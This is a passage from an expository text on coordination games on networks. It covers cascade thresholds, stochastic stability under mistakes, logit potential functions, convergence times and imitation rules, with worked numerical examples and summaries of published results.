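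But extra links help only if they lead to cooperators. On a grid without diagonals, we can add links by adding dimensions, from a square grid with 4 neighbours to a cubic one with 6 and so on. However many dimensions there are, a player facing a flat front of cooperators has just one of them as a neighbour. Morris's threshold for these grids is 1/k, and the baseline has q = c/(αk), so cooperation could spread from a finite group only if α were at least c, and the baseline assumes that α is less than c.

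### The cascade condition on random networks

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) studies the same kind of share threshold on large random networks, starting from one or very few adopters. *Dynamics of diffusion on monoplex and multiplex networks* (2021) derives Watts's rule from a pairwise coordination game, so his threshold is our q. Adopters in Watts's model never switch back. Langtry and colleagues think this assumption fits decisions such as learning a language or getting vaccinated better than it fits using collaborative software, where the first adopters may give up before anyone joins them.

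On a large, sparse random network, a player next to the first adopter almost certainly has no other adopting neighbour. A player with k neighbours will adopt after just one of them does if 1/k ≥ q, so only players with at most 1/q links adopt in response. Watts calls these players vulnerable. The choice can spread widely only if vulnerable players are sufficiently connected to one another.

To see when they are, follow a random link out of an adopter. If p_k is the fraction of players with k links and z is the average degree, the link leads to a player with k links with probability kp_k/z. (Well-connected players are at the end of more links, so they are easier to reach.) If that player is vulnerable, he or she adopts and has k − 1 other links along which the choice can travel. The spread keeps going if each link leads on average to more than one such new link. Writing v_k for the probability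 that a player with k links is vulnerable, we get Watts's cascade condition:

Σ k(k − 1) v_k p_k > z.

Watts illustrates this with a threshold of 0.18, at which players with up to five links are vulnerable. On a standard random graph with average degree 3, each link leads to about 1.9 new ones, so a cascade can take off. At average degree 9, each link leads to only about 0.2 new ones, because few players have five or fewer links. Cascades can take off at average degrees between about 1 and 5.8. Below this range, extra links help by joining the small pieces of the network. Above it, extra links block the spread by making players too hard to persuade.

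Near the upper limit, cascades rarely grow large, but those that do reach almost every player. When Watts simulated 1,000 players with an average degree of 6.14, only one of 1,000 trials produced a large cascade, and it spread to practically the entire network. Once enough players have adopted, the many links expose others to several adopters at once, which persuades players whom no single neighbour could have persuaded.

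This kind of cascade requires a very attractive choice. On standard random graphs, no average degree satisfies the condition if q is above 1/4. In the running example, the payoff when both players choose A would have to rise from 10 to at least 19 to bring q down to 1/4.

The upper limit also depends on all players having the same threshold, or at least on few having very low ones. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) finds that whether extra links help or hurt depends on how many thresholds are close to zero. For example, if a fifth of players would follow a single adopter however many neighbours they have, then on a random graph with average degree z, each link leads on average to at least 0.2z new ones, so cascades are possible whenever z is above 5.

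### The same start under both rules

A single adopter can't be used to compare Watts's model with the baseline, because in the baseline one cooperating neighbour is never enough to make a player prefer cooperating. The following table instead assumes that a random 30% of a large population starts with the better choice, and gives the fraction of players whose neighbours would then make them prefer it. The middle column uses the baseline with c = 0.5 and α = 0.1, where a player gains from cooperating if there are six or more cooperators. The last column uses the running example.

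| Links per player | At least 6 cooperating neighbours | At least 4/7 of neighbours choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.4% | 13% |
| 14 | 22% | 3% |
| 28 | 89% | 0.3% |

With more links, a player's neighbourhood resembles the whole population more closely. In the running example, this means that no player has mostly A-neighbours by chance. In the baseline, a typical player with 28 links has eight or nine cooperating neighbours, which is more than enough.

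Extra links can also help A under a share threshold. If 70% start with A, the fraction of players who prefer it rises from 87% with 7 links to 95% with 28. More links make a population more likely to move toward the convention its starting share favors, but they don't change the tipping point. This fits simulations of best response, covered later, in which the number of links per player has no effect on which convention wins.

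### Which situations have a fixed cost?

One way to decide which rule suits a real situation is to ask whether people pay once for something they can use with many partners, or lose something each time they deal with someone who chose differently.

Learning a card game is a one-off effort. *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* gives the example of someone who wants to learn bridge if at least three friends play. Friends who don't play are no obstacle, so a person with more friends is more likely to find three who do. A fax machine is similar, since its owner buys it once and can then use it with everyone else who has one. Watts also mentions fax machines, but his model uses the share of a person's contacts who have adopted something, not the number, on the grounds that each signal matters less when a person receives more of them. This is a good argument when people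 are trying to learn from others which of two products is better, but it is less convincing for a machine whose usefulness depends on how many people its owner can reach.

When text editors are partly incompatible, someone who switches has trouble working with every colleague who doesn't, so a larger office brings more trouble as well as more benefits. Centola and Macy's example of a share threshold is littering, where a person's willingness to refrain may depend on how many neighbours refrain relative to how many litter. They contrast this with an urban legend, which may become credible once a person has heard it from enough people, regardless of how many have never mentioned it. The test in both cases, as with the editors, is whether people who haven't adopted the behaviour or belief discourage others from adopting it.

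Some cases are harder to classify. *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) models people as adopting group chats and multiplayer games once a certain share of their friends have, so a user with 200 friends needs ten times as many adopters among them as a user with 20. If people can install a new chat app and keep their old ones, a threshold based on a fixed number of friends seems at least as plausible. A share threshold makes more sense if time spent in the new chat means missing conversations in the old one.

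Many choices involve both kinds of cost. Suppose that A in the running example is a text editor with a one-off price equivalent to 7 units of payoff. Choosing it is worthwhile if 3m − 4(k − m) ≥ 7, which means that the share of A-neighbours must be at least

m/k = 4/7 + 1/k.

A player with 7 colleagues needs 71% of them to use A, one with 14 needs 64%, and one with 70 needs 59%. The first few extra links help a lot by spreading the price over more colleagues, but no number of links can bring the required share below 57%. Lowering it further requires changing the payoffs from each interaction, for instance by making the editors more compatible.

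## If players sometimes make mistakes, which convention wins in the long run, and how soon?

Without mistakes, a population that reaches a convention never leaves it. But people sometimes pick the wrong text editor by accident, try another out of curiosity, or join an office without knowing what everyone else uses. If enough of them do this at about the same time, switching becomes the best response for the others too, and the convention changes. Either convention can be replaced this way, but one is usually much easier to replace than the other.

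### Counting mistakes

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population in which the more successful choice tends to spread, but players occasionally choose differently. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players respond to an incomplete sample of others' past choices and also make occasional mistakes. In both models the population can eventually reach any state, so what matters is how much time it spends in each. A state is stochastically stable if its share of that time stays above zero as the mistake rate, ε, goes to zero.

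To find the stochastically stable convention, we count the mistakes needed to leave each one. In a group of 100 players who are all linked to one another and have the payoffs of the running example (10, 0, 7 and 4), a player prefers A only when at least 57 of the other 99 choose it. If everyone is on B, 57 players must therefore choose A by mistake before the rest will follow. If everyone is on A, 43 mistakes are enough, because a player on A wants to switch once 43 of the others choose B.

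The chance of 57 simultaneous mistakes is of the order of ε⁵⁷, and the chance of 43 is of the order of ε⁴³. Their ratio, ε¹⁴, approaches zero as mistakes become rarer, so the population spends nearly all its time on B, even though each player's payoff is two and a half times as high on A. Even if everyone revises in every round and errs 10% of the time, an escape from B is over 20 trillion times less likely in any given round than an escape from A.

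Mistakes therefore favour the risk-dominant convention, which in a large population is always the harder one to leave. A would win if the payoff when both players choose A were 13 instead of 10. The threshold share of A players would then be 2/5, so leaving B would take 40 mistakes and leaving A would take 60.

### How one mistake can convert a whole ring

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, asked what happens when players meet only a few neighbours. Weidenholzer sets out the argument for players on a ring. In the simplest case, each player has one neighbour on either side. In the running example, B is the better choice if at least one of them plays B.

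If everyone on the ring plays A and Ann then chooses B by mistake, both of her neighbours want to switch to B, while she wants to go back to A. When players revise one at a time in random order, a neighbour moves before she does with probability 2/3. If one does, there are two adjacent B-players, and B spreads from them as it does along a line, whether the ring has a hundred players or a million.

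Switching back to A takes many more mistakes. Any two adjacent B-players who remain will restart the spread of B, so the mistakes have to break up every such pair, which takes at least 50 mistakes on a ring of 100. B still wins in the long run, as it does when all 100 players are linked to one another, but switching to B now takes 1 mistake instead of 43, and switching back to A takes at least 50 instead of 57.

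On a ring with r neighbours on each side, r + 1 adjacent B-players are always enough for B to start spreading. Moving the whole population away from B takes at least one mistake for every r + 1 players. B is therefore the only stochastically stable state if the population is larger than (r + 1)².

On a square grid with four neighbours per player, by contrast, a player needs two B-neighbours to prefer B, and someone next to the flat edge of a block of B-players has only one. The block therefore cannot grow without mistakes, as Morris's results imply. But if one player just outside the edge chooses B by mistake, the players beside them have two B-neighbours and switch too, and the whole row fills up. Another mistake then starts the next row. The change to B never needs more than two mistakes at once, because each intermediate state lasts until the next mistake. Ellison's illustration, which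 Weidenholzer retells, is that a mouse evolves into a bat much faster if a mouse with only a flap of skin can survive.

### Mistakes that depend on their cost

So far every mistake has been equally likely, but people may be less likely to make a mistake that costs them more. Economists often model this with the logit rule, which Lawrence Blume was the first to study in this setting according to *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012). A player whose choices would pay U_A and U_B chooses A with probability

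1 / (1 + e^(β(U_B − U_A))).

Mistakes are rarer when β is higher. Suppose Ann has three neighbours and only Bob plays A, so her payoff is 10 from A and 15 from B. With β = 0.2, she chooses A 27% of the time. If Bob switched to B, her payoff from A would be 12 lower than from B, and she would choose A only 8% of the time.

We can find the long-run outcome of this rule from a potential function, which is a single number for the whole population that changes by exactly as much as the payoff of whoever revises. For the pairwise game it is

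V = (R − T) × (number of A–A links) + (P − S) × (number of B–B links).

A player who switches from B to A creates an A–A link with each of the m neighbours who play A and removes a B–B link with each of the other k − m. The potential changes by m(R − T) − (k − m)(P − S), which is also the change in the player's payoff.

In the running example, each A–A link counts 3, each B–B link counts 4, and mixed links count 0. The eight players in two groups of four have 16 links, so the potential V is 48 if everyone chooses A and 64 if everyone chooses B. If one group chooses A and the other B, V is 42, although this is also an equilibrium. When players revise one at a time, the share of time spent in each state is proportional to e^(βV). At β = 1, the population spends about nine million times as long with everyone on B as with everyone on A.

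All-A scores R − T per link and all-B scores P − S per link. No mixed state can beat both, because mixed links add nothing to the score. The convention with the higher score per link therefore wins on every graph, and extra links only increase its lead.

### Why the number of links decides the baseline game

In the baseline game, the potential is

V = α × (number of links between cooperators) − c × (number of cooperators).

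This is 0 if nobody cooperates. If all N players cooperate and each has k links, there are Nk/2 links and the potential is N(αk/2 − c). Full cooperation therefore has the higher potential exactly when

αk > 2c.

A partly cooperative state can't beat both conventions on such a graph, because its cooperators have on average at most k links to other cooperators.

With c = 0.5 and α = 0.1, full cooperation wins in the long run if players have more than ten links each. The potential per player is −0.05 with 9 links and 0.1 with 12. This condition, αk > 2c, is also the condition for cooperation to be risk-dominant. The starting share of cooperators does not affect the long-run outcome. With 9 links, a population that has reached full cooperation will eventually lose it and then spend most of its time without cooperation, even though everyone was better off under full cooperation.

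When players have different numbers of links, partial cooperation can win in the long run. Dall'Asta gives a potential function for threshold games on any graph, with the baseline as a special case. For example, suppose twelve players are all linked to one another, and twelve others form a separate ring with four links each. Full cooperation has a potential of 0.1 × 90 − 0.5 × 24 = −3. If only the fully linked group cooperates, the potential is 0.1 × 66 − 0.5 × 12 = 0.6, which is the highest possible, so in the long run that group cooperates most of the time and the ring doesn't.

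Cooperation can persist even when the average degree is below ten, as in this network, where it is 7.5. It requires some group whose members have on average more than 2c/α links to one another. Other players can then join with fewer links. A player with six links to the cooperating group raises the potential by 0.1 by joining, because the potential already includes the existing cooperators' costs. Adding links to the network can enlarge but never shrink the largest group that cooperates in the long run.

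### Does the kind of mistake matter?

In the pairwise game, the risk-dominant convention wins under many kinds of mistake. Newton (2018), in *Building Stable Conventions*, credits Marcin Peski with proving in 2010 that it is stochastically stable on any network even when all mistakes are equally likely. But it may not be the only stochastically stable state. On a star, where everyone else is linked only to one central player, a single mistake by that player can make all the others switch from either convention to the other, so both are stochastically stable if all mistakes are equally likely. Under the logit rule, only B is stochastically stable in the running example, because a central player with 20 neighbours loses 80 by leaving the B-convention and only 60 by leaving the A-convention.

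Newton proves a more general result for players whose chance of making a mistake depends only on what they themselves would lose by it. If a larger loss never makes a mistake more likely, the risk-dominant convention is stochastically stable on any network. The players can follow different rules, as long as each rule has this property.

The result can reverse if the probability of a mistake depends on which convention the population is in. Weidenholzer describes an objection of this kind by James Bergin and Barton Lipman. Players who are content with the A-convention might make mistakes with probability ε², while those in the worse B-convention make them with probability ε. Among 100 fully linked players, the probability of leaving A is then of order ε⁸⁶, compared with ε⁵⁷ for leaving B, so A wins. This is a serious problem for mistake counting, because dissatisfied people may well experiment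 more. Newton cites experiments that support a model in which players usually choose their best response and deviate from it partly on purpose.

The objection is weaker on a large ring. A single mistake, with probability of order ε², would be enough to leave A, but leaving B would still take at least 50 mistakes on a ring of 100. The mistake rates would have to differ enormously to change which convention wins.

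Adding an option that nobody would deliberately choose can also change the result among fully linked players, a point Weidenholzer attributes to Kim and Wong. In one example, a third choice, C, always pays −1,200, and a player whose opponent chooses C gets −400 from playing A or −800 from playing B. If one of 100 players on B chooses C by mistake, each of the others would get −408 in total from B and −400 from A. They switch to A, so a single mistake overturns the B-convention. But on a large ring, the effect stays local and B recovers.

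If players give their neighbours' payoffs the same weight as their own, they value joint A at 20, a mismatch at 7 and joint B at 8. They then prefer A when more than 1/14 of their neighbours choose it, so A becomes risk-dominant by a wide margin. Newton's analysis covers both these players and selfish ones. Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021), in *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?*, describe cases in which imitation with mistakes selects the Pareto-dominant convention.

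### How long the better convention can take

Even when the long run favours the better convention, players may take far too long to reach it. Suppose the payoff when both players choose A is 13, which makes A both Pareto-dominant and risk-dominant, and everyone starts on B.

Among 100 fully linked players, 40 have to make a mistake in the same round. If everyone revises in every round and errs 10% of the time, this takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ rounds on average, or about 11 million years at one round per second. Rarer mistakes make the long-run prediction sharper but lengthen the wait. Weidenholzer recounts Mailath and colleagues' example of the QWERTY keyboard, which many people regard as inefficient. It has so many users that independent mistakes are very unlikely to replace it within any reasonable time.

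Ellison concluded that in a large population where everyone meets everyone, history largely determines which convention people follow. On a ring, the number of mistakes needed to change the convention doesn't depend on the population's size, so people can reach the predicted long-run convention much sooner.

A small group can also change conventions quickly when all its members are linked. With ten players, four simultaneous mistakes are enough, and at the same 10% mistake rate this happens about once every 80 rounds. A fully linked group of 100 takes longer because more players must make mistakes at once.

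The potential function allows a similar comparison under the logit rule. On the way from B to A, the population has to pass through states with a lower potential than all-B, like a hiker crossing a valley to reach a higher hill. When mistakes are rare, the waiting time grows roughly as e^(β × depth), where the depth is measured along the easiest route. For joint A at 13, each A–A link counts 6 and each B–B link counts 4, which gives these depths:

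| Network | Links per player | Depth of the valley | Depth divided by links per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, any size | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Large square grid, any size | 4 | 32 | 8 |
| 10 players, all linked | 9 | 84 | 9 |
| 100 players, all linked | 99 | 8,040 | 81 |

On the ring, the first player to switch to A removes two B–B links worth 4 each, so the potential falls by 8. Each player who then switches next to an existing A-player adds an A–A link worth 6 and removes a B–B link worth 4, so the potential rises from then on. When everyone is linked to everyone else, each new A-player lowers the potential until about 40% of the population has switched.

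The difference arises partly because players with more neighbours lose more from a mistake. The last column removes this effect by averaging payoffs over neighbours. The valley is still about nine times as deep among 100 fully linked players as among ten.

### Why the pattern of links matters more than their number

Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, worked out how the waiting time depends on the graph when mistakes are very rare. They consider every order in which players could switch to the favoured choice and look for the one with the lowest barrier for mistakes to overcome. A good order keeps few links between players who have switched and those who haven't at every stage. To allow for the worst starting point, they repeat this for every part of the network.

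The number h measures the advantage of the favoured choice, and equals k/5 for a player with k neighbours when joint A pays 13. On networks where players link only to others nearby in a low-dimensional space, the depth of the valley stays bounded however large the population is. A block of A-players forms somewhere by chance and, if it is large enough, tends to grow faster than mistakes erode it, a process physicists call nucleation.

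On a random graph where every player has k links, the valley's depth grows in proportion to the population if h is below k − 2, so the waiting time grows exponentially. With four links per player, h is 0.8, well below the limit of 2. Players on a square grid also have four links, the same payoffs and the same favoured convention, but their valley doesn't deepen as the population grows. Montanari and Saberi therefore conclude that the number of neighbours is not the key property.

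A random graph has no good place for a new convention to start, because almost any sizeable group has many links to outsiders, who draw its members back to the old choice. On a grid, by contrast, a compact block has many more links inside it than across its edge.

Adding long-distance links to a grid can also make the waiting time grow exponentially with the population, if the chance of a link falls slowly enough with distance and the advantage of the favoured choice is small. If the chance falls faster, the new convention spreads much as it does on a grid without these links, but small, highly connected regions delay the last stages.

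Separate groups can shorten the wait for A even when they block its spread from group to group. In Morris's chain of nine-player groups, A cannot spread without mistakes, because the contagion threshold is only 1/10 and A needs 40% of a player's neighbours. But five mistakes within one group are enough to make its other members switch. Each member then has eight A-neighbours out of ten, twice the required share, so the group can keep playing A even if the other groups have not switched. A single group of hundreds would be much harder to convert.

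Slow convergence may leave a population on neither convention. Dall'Asta studied threshold games, mostly on random graphs, and found that full coordination can be stochastically stable while best response gets stuck in one of many poorer equilibria, whose number grows exponentially with the population. Learning from a long memory of past play can cause the same problem.

These delays arise when the population has to cross a valley. *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision* (Blume, 1993) examines players on a grid who make no mistakes but revise in random order. If two players who both chose A each received a payoff of 20, a player would prefer A with only one A-neighbour out of four. Two neighbouring A-players would then lead everyone to switch to A, and even a lone A-player would do so with probability 4/5. Blume also shows that, without mistakes, convergence is faster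 when everyone interacts with everyone than when players interact only with local neighbours. Once a fully linked population is past the tipping point, everyone immediately prefers to switch, whereas on a grid the new choice has to spread from neighbour to neighbour.

### When extra links shorten the wait

In the baseline game, a fully linked population can escape from non-cooperation quickly. With c = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the potential falls by at most 1.5 as people start to cooperate, reaches its lowest point at five or six cooperators, and then rises. The drop is the same for 20 players or 20,000, because non-cooperating neighbours do not reduce a cooperator's payoff.

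Populations on sparser random graphs take longer to reach the long-run convention. In Montanari and Saberi's notation, the advantage of cooperation is h = k − 2c/α. Since the baseline assumes α < c, h is always below k − 2. For any fixed number of links, the waiting time on a random graph therefore grows exponentially with the population, even where full cooperation wins in the long run.

More links per player reduce the number of mistakes needed to tip a population of a given size. Among 1,000 players, the tipping share c/(αk) is about 250 people if everyone has 20 links, 50 if everyone has 100 links, and 5 if everyone is linked to everyone else.

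When players have enough links, ordinary mistakes are enough for cooperation to take over, and the pattern of links hardly matters. Suppose every player has 200 neighbours and 5% of the population cooperates by mistake in a given round. The average player then has ten cooperating neighbours, and about 94% of players have the six or more that make cooperation worthwhile. These figures are the same on a ring, a grid or a random graph, and cooperation can take over within a few rounds. In the pairwise game with joint A at 13, however, a player with 200 neighbours would need 80 of them to choose A, and at the same error rate only about ten would do so by mistake.

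## Can copying successful neighbours lead to the better convention?

With the payoffs of the running example (10, 0, 7 and 4), best responders who sometimes make mistakes choose B most of the time. Imitators copy the people who earned the most. While both choices are in use, these are often A-players whose neighbours also choose A, so imitation can spread A among people who would each lose by switching alone.

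### How a cluster of A-players grows

Suppose the players sit on a ring, and everyone plays with the two nearest people on each side. A long row of A-players ends with Eve, Carl and Ann. A long row of B-players starts next to Ann, beginning with Bob, Dina and Fred.

| Player | Choice | A-neighbours | B-neighbours | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | A | 4 | 0 | 40 |
| Carl | A | 3 | 1 | 30 |
| Ann | A | 2 | 2 | 20 |
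| Bob | B | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| Dina | B | 1 | 3 | 19 |
| Fred | B | 0 | 4 | 16 |

Ann plays A and Bob plays B. Each has two A-neighbours and two B-neighbours, so playing B gives a payoff of 22 and playing A gives 20. Under best response, Bob therefore stays with B and Ann switches to it, so B spreads. Under imitate-the-best, Bob switches to A because Carl earned 30 with it, and Ann stays with A because Eve earned 40 with it, so A spreads.

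Bob's payoff falls from 22 to 20 when he switches. But Dina is now in the position Bob was in, and she sees Ann earning 30. Bob's payoff rises to 30 when Dina switches and to 40 when Fred follows.

The spread of A depends on two A-players getting a higher payoff from each other than two B-players do. In the rewritten game, two A-players get only 3 each, and a B-player among A-players gets 0. An A-player surrounded by A-players then gets 12 in total, while a B-player surrounded by B-players gets 16, so Bob copies Fred and stays with B.

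On this ring, four A-players in a row are enough to convert everyone, whatever the others are doing. The middle two each have at least three A-neighbours and earn at least 30, while no B-player can earn more than 28, so all four keep choosing A and the players next to them switch to it. Leaving the B-convention therefore takes at most four mistakes, while leaving the A-convention takes at least one in every stretch of four players, or at least 25 on a ring of 100. This makes A the only stochastically stable state if the ring has more than 16 players. Under best response, B is the only stochastically stable state on the same ring.

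The same reasoning works with more neighbours, but the numbers grow:

| Neighbours on each side | Links per player | A-players in a row that are sure to spread | Ring size above which A is sure to win in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 81 |
| 10 | 20 | 16 | 256 |

With only one neighbour on each side, A loses. The last A-player in a row earns 10 and the first B-player earns 11, so the B-player has no reason to switch. A lone B-player among A-players earns 14, more than either neighbour, so it keeps choosing B. Single mistakes can therefore gradually replace A with B, while restoring A takes three mistakes together.

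In *Imitation, local interactions, and efficiency*, Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2006) found that, for rings in general, the number of neighbours determines which convention imitators select. Later authors have described this result in opposite ways. Raducha and San Miguel say the Pareto-dominant convention can win only when players have more than a threshold number of neighbours and the population is large enough, while Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say a larger neighbourhood favours the risk-dominant convention. The running example fits both descriptions, because going from one neighbour on each side to two lets A spread, but every further increase raises the population size A needs.

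The copying rule also matters. Khan, Peeters and colleagues (2014), in *Network characteristics enabling efficient coordination*, cite work by Chen and others on a ring where each player has one neighbour on each side and copies the choice with the highest average payoff. In this setting the inefficient convention is always stochastically stable, although under some conditions the efficient one is too.

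### Meeting one partner at a time

Imitation loses its advantage when everyone plays with everyone else. Among 100 players, A-players earn more than B-players only when at least 59 people choose A, which is close to the number needed to make A the best response. Mailath and colleagues' model, in which the more successful choice spreads, therefore selects the risk-dominant convention.

Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996) changed one assumption. Their players meet a single randomly drawn partner in each round and can then copy anyone in the population. If the population is large enough, it reaches the Pareto-dominant convention in the long run.

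In the running example, two mistakes can be enough to leave the B-convention. If two of 100 people on B choose A by mistake and happen to meet, they earn 10 each while everyone else earns 4, so everyone copies them. Leaving the A-convention takes at least 50 mistakes, because as long as more than half the population chooses A, at least two A-players must meet each other, and they earn 10 while no B-player earns more than 7.

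The payoffs are the same as when everyone plays with everyone, but under that arrangement two A-players would also play with 98 B-players and get nothing from them. With one partner per round, two A-players who happen to meet get a high payoff that no other matches pull down. Memory can have a similar effect. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a 2008 result that imitators who remember enough past rounds select the Pareto-dominant convention even when everyone plays with everyone.

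In Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, players have random partners and see the whole population. Khan (2014) kept the random partners but let players see only their neighbours on a network. The Pareto-dominant convention is then always stochastically stable, but the other convention may be too. Khan and colleagues report that only the Pareto-dominant convention is stochastically stable if everyone has at least four neighbours or if everyone has the same number of neighbours.

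The number four comes from how many payoffs two mistakes can spoil. If two people in an A-population choose B by mistake, they can spoil only their own payoffs and those of the two A-players they meet, at most four in total. Someone with four neighbours sees five payoffs, including their own, so at least one of them is a 10 earned with A. Two mistakes can therefore never dislodge A, although they can dislodge B.

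These results describe the long run, which a population may take a long time to reach. In the published version of their paper, Khan, Peeters and colleagues (2015) simulated the same model without mistakes on networks of 100 to 300 players with about 4, 6 or 8 links each. The outcome depended mostly on the share of players who started with the better choice. Other factors, including network structure, mattered only within a small range of starting shares.

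### Seeing further than one plays

On the ring with one neighbour on each side, A was stuck because the first B-player could see only the last A-player, who earned 10. The A-player two places away earns 20. If people can see that far, the B-player switches, and A spreads along the whole ring.

In *Contagion and Efficiency*, Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2008) study players who interact only with their neighbours but can see some people beyond them, and who imitate successful choices. They prove that, for a large class of networks, if interactions are "not too global" and information is fluid enough, only the efficient choice can spread from a small group to the whole population. This holds even when the other choice is risk-dominant.

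For a ring where each of N people plays with r others on each side, their conditions are that people see further than r places and that

N > (2r + 1)².

In a block of 2r + 1 A-players, the middle one has only A-neighbours and earns 10 per link, which no B-player can match. Everyone in the block can see this player, and so can the people just outside it, who see at least r + 1 places away, so the block grows. Creating such a block takes at most 2r + 1 mistakes, while preventing every such block takes at least N/(2r + 1). A wins if N/(2r + 1) is larger than 2r + 1. This condition holds in rings of at least 10 players when each has one neighbour on each side, and of at least 442 when each has ten on each side.

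The argument works for any payoffs where A is Pareto-dominant and a lone B-player is worse off than a pair of A-players. If people see only those they play with, the exact payoffs matter, as they did when the A-players fell short, 10 to 11.

In *More neighbors, more efficiency* (Cui, 2014), players imitate a neighbour whose payoff from a single interaction is above the average payoff per interaction, and they sometimes make mistakes. Judging success by single interactions helps A for the same reason that random matching does. An A-player with one A-neighbour and nine B-neighbours gets only 10 in total, but that 10 comes from one interaction, and a B-player can't get that much from one interaction. The paper gives sufficient conditions for each of the two conventions to emerge on an arbitrary fixed network.

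Wider information matters even more when one person can ruin the outcome for a whole group. Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2010) study such a game in *Imitation and the Role of Information in Overcoming Coordination Failures*. Each player's payoff is the lowest effort in their neighbourhood minus the cost of their own effort. One example is a computer program that fails if any of its subroutines has a bug.

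Suppose people choose effort 1 or 2, and each earns the lowest effort among themselves and their neighbours, minus half their own effort. If everyone chooses 2, each person earns 1. If one person then slips to 1, that person earns 0.5 and their neighbours earn 0, because the neighbours still make the high effort but no longer benefit from it. The person who slipped sees no one earning more, so they don't switch back. When people see only those they interact with, the lowest effort therefore wins in the long run on every network, under both imitate-the-best and proportional imitation. When they also receive information from elsewhere, they can learn that groups choosing 2 earn 1. High effort then wins if the network contains more non-overlapping neighbourhoods than there are players in the smallest neighbourhood.

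Imitation requires information that best response doesn't. Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025), in *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, point out that imitators must know about their neighbours' neighbours to judge how successful their neighbours are, while someone using a coordination rule needs to know only what the neighbours chose. This is a real obstacle if Bob has to work out Carl's payoff from the choices of everyone Carl deals with, but a smaller one if Bob can see how well Carl is doing. Best response, however, requires a player who has never tried A to know what payoff it would give.

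### A million simulated rings

The theorems cover separate parts of a large range of possible models. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explored the models in between with about 1.12 million simulations of imitate-the-best on rings of 20 to 60 players. When two players met, each got 1 if both chose A and 0.7 if both chose B. If their choices differed, the B-player got 0.5 and the A-player got nothing. The share threshold was therefore 58%, close to that of the running example. Each simulation randomly set how far along the ring players interacted, how far they could see and how often they made mistakes (1% to 10% of the time). Half the simulations also randomly set the probability that a given pair of neighbours played in a given round, while in the other half all neighbours played in every round.

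The following table shows how often the population was on A, as a percentage of the time it spent on either convention.

| Condition | All simulations | Neighbours always play | Neighbours play at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| People see further than they play | 74.7 | 63.9 | 85.5 |
| They don't | 39.0 | 26.4 | 51.7 |
| N > (2r + 1)² | 93.6 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
| N is smaller | 51.3 | 38.1 | 64.6 |
| Both theorem conditions hold | 99.2 | 98.3 | 100 |
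| At least one fails | 51.1 | 38.1 | 64.3 |

The last two rows show that the 2008 theorem predicts well even when mistakes are fairly common, and that A often wins even when the theorem's conditions aren't met. With at most 60 players, N > (2r + 1)² holds only if each player has no more than three neighbours on each side, so most of the simulated rings were too densely connected to meet this condition.

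More interaction consistently made A less likely. In a regression controlling for the ring's size, how far people could see and how often neighbours played, adding one neighbour on each side lowered the odds of being on A by about 17%. Raising the chance that neighbours play in a given round from 50% to 100% lowered the odds by more than 80%. Some technical choices that matter in proofs made almost no difference here. The population was on A 55.8% of the time when everyone revised at once and 55.9% when some players skipped their turn.

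The starting point still had a large influence after 200,000 rounds. Populations that began with a majority on A were on A 74.0% of the time, compared with 37.1% for those that began with a majority on B. So these simulations don't measure only the long-run behaviour that the theorems describe. The effects of interaction and information stayed in the same direction when Alós-Ferrer and colleagues controlled for the starting share.

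*Imitation, network size, and efficiency* (2021) reports a separate set of more than 100,000 simulations that tested the 2006 paper's condition on population size. The efficient convention also prevailed in many cases that violated the condition, and its advantage shrank gradually as the violation grew.

### Random graphs with unequal payoffs

Raducha and San Miguel compared all three update rules on random graphs where everyone has the same number of links. They used 1,000 players with between 8 and 999 links each, and 10,000 players with 8 links each. Each run started with about half the players on A, and nobody made mistakes.

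They rescaled the payoffs so that two A-players each get 1 and two B-players each get 0. When an A-player meets a B-player, the A-player gets S and the B-player gets T, and only these two payoffs vary. A is then risk-dominant when T < S + 1, and B when T > S + 1. In the running example, S becomes −2/3 and T becomes 1/2, so B is narrowly risk-dominant.

Under both best response and proportional imitation, the population chose convention A on one side of the line T = S + 1 and convention B on the other, regardless of the number of links or players.

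Under imitate-the-best, sparse graphs moved the boundary in A's favour, and the population could reach A even when B was clearly risk-dominant. This advantage shrank as links were added and disappeared on the complete graph. There, everyone has the same neighbours, and copying the top earner amounts to a best response.

Raducha and San Miguel measured the shift in a game where two A-players get 2 each and two B-players get 1 each. When an A-player meets a B-player, the A-player loses b and the B-player gets 0. A is risk-dominant when b is below 1. A won at higher values of b on sparse graphs than on dense ones. The largest value of b + 1 at which A won was proportional to k^(−0.17), where k is the number of links per player, up to about 250 links. Each tenfold increase in k cut this limit on b + 1 by about a third.

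Luck probably explains most of the effect. In the running example, one more A-neighbour is worth 10 to an A-player but only 3 to a B-player, so luck with neighbours mainly affects A-players' payoffs. When half the population chooses A, players with 8 links earn an average of 40 from A and 44 from B. Players with one standard deviation more A-neighbours than average earn about 54 from A and 48 from B. With 800 links, the averages are 4,000 and 4,400, and the lucky players earn about 4,141 and 4,442. The gap between the averages grows in proportion to the number of links, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number.

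This also fits the results for random partners and for neighbours who play only some of the time. Fewer interactions make payoffs more variable, and imitators who copy the top earner notice only the good outcomes. The risk-seeking learners in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* similarly give extra weight to good outcomes, which leads them to the better convention without imitating anyone.

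### When payoffs have only a weak influence

Imitate-the-best is an extreme rule, because a difference of one unit in payoff decides what a player does. In 2006, Ohtsuki and Nowak, in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, analysed the opposite extreme, called weak selection, in which payoffs only slightly change the chance that someone is copied. Their calculation is an approximation for very large random graphs where everyone has the same number of links, k, which must be at least 3. Two of their rules are relevant here:

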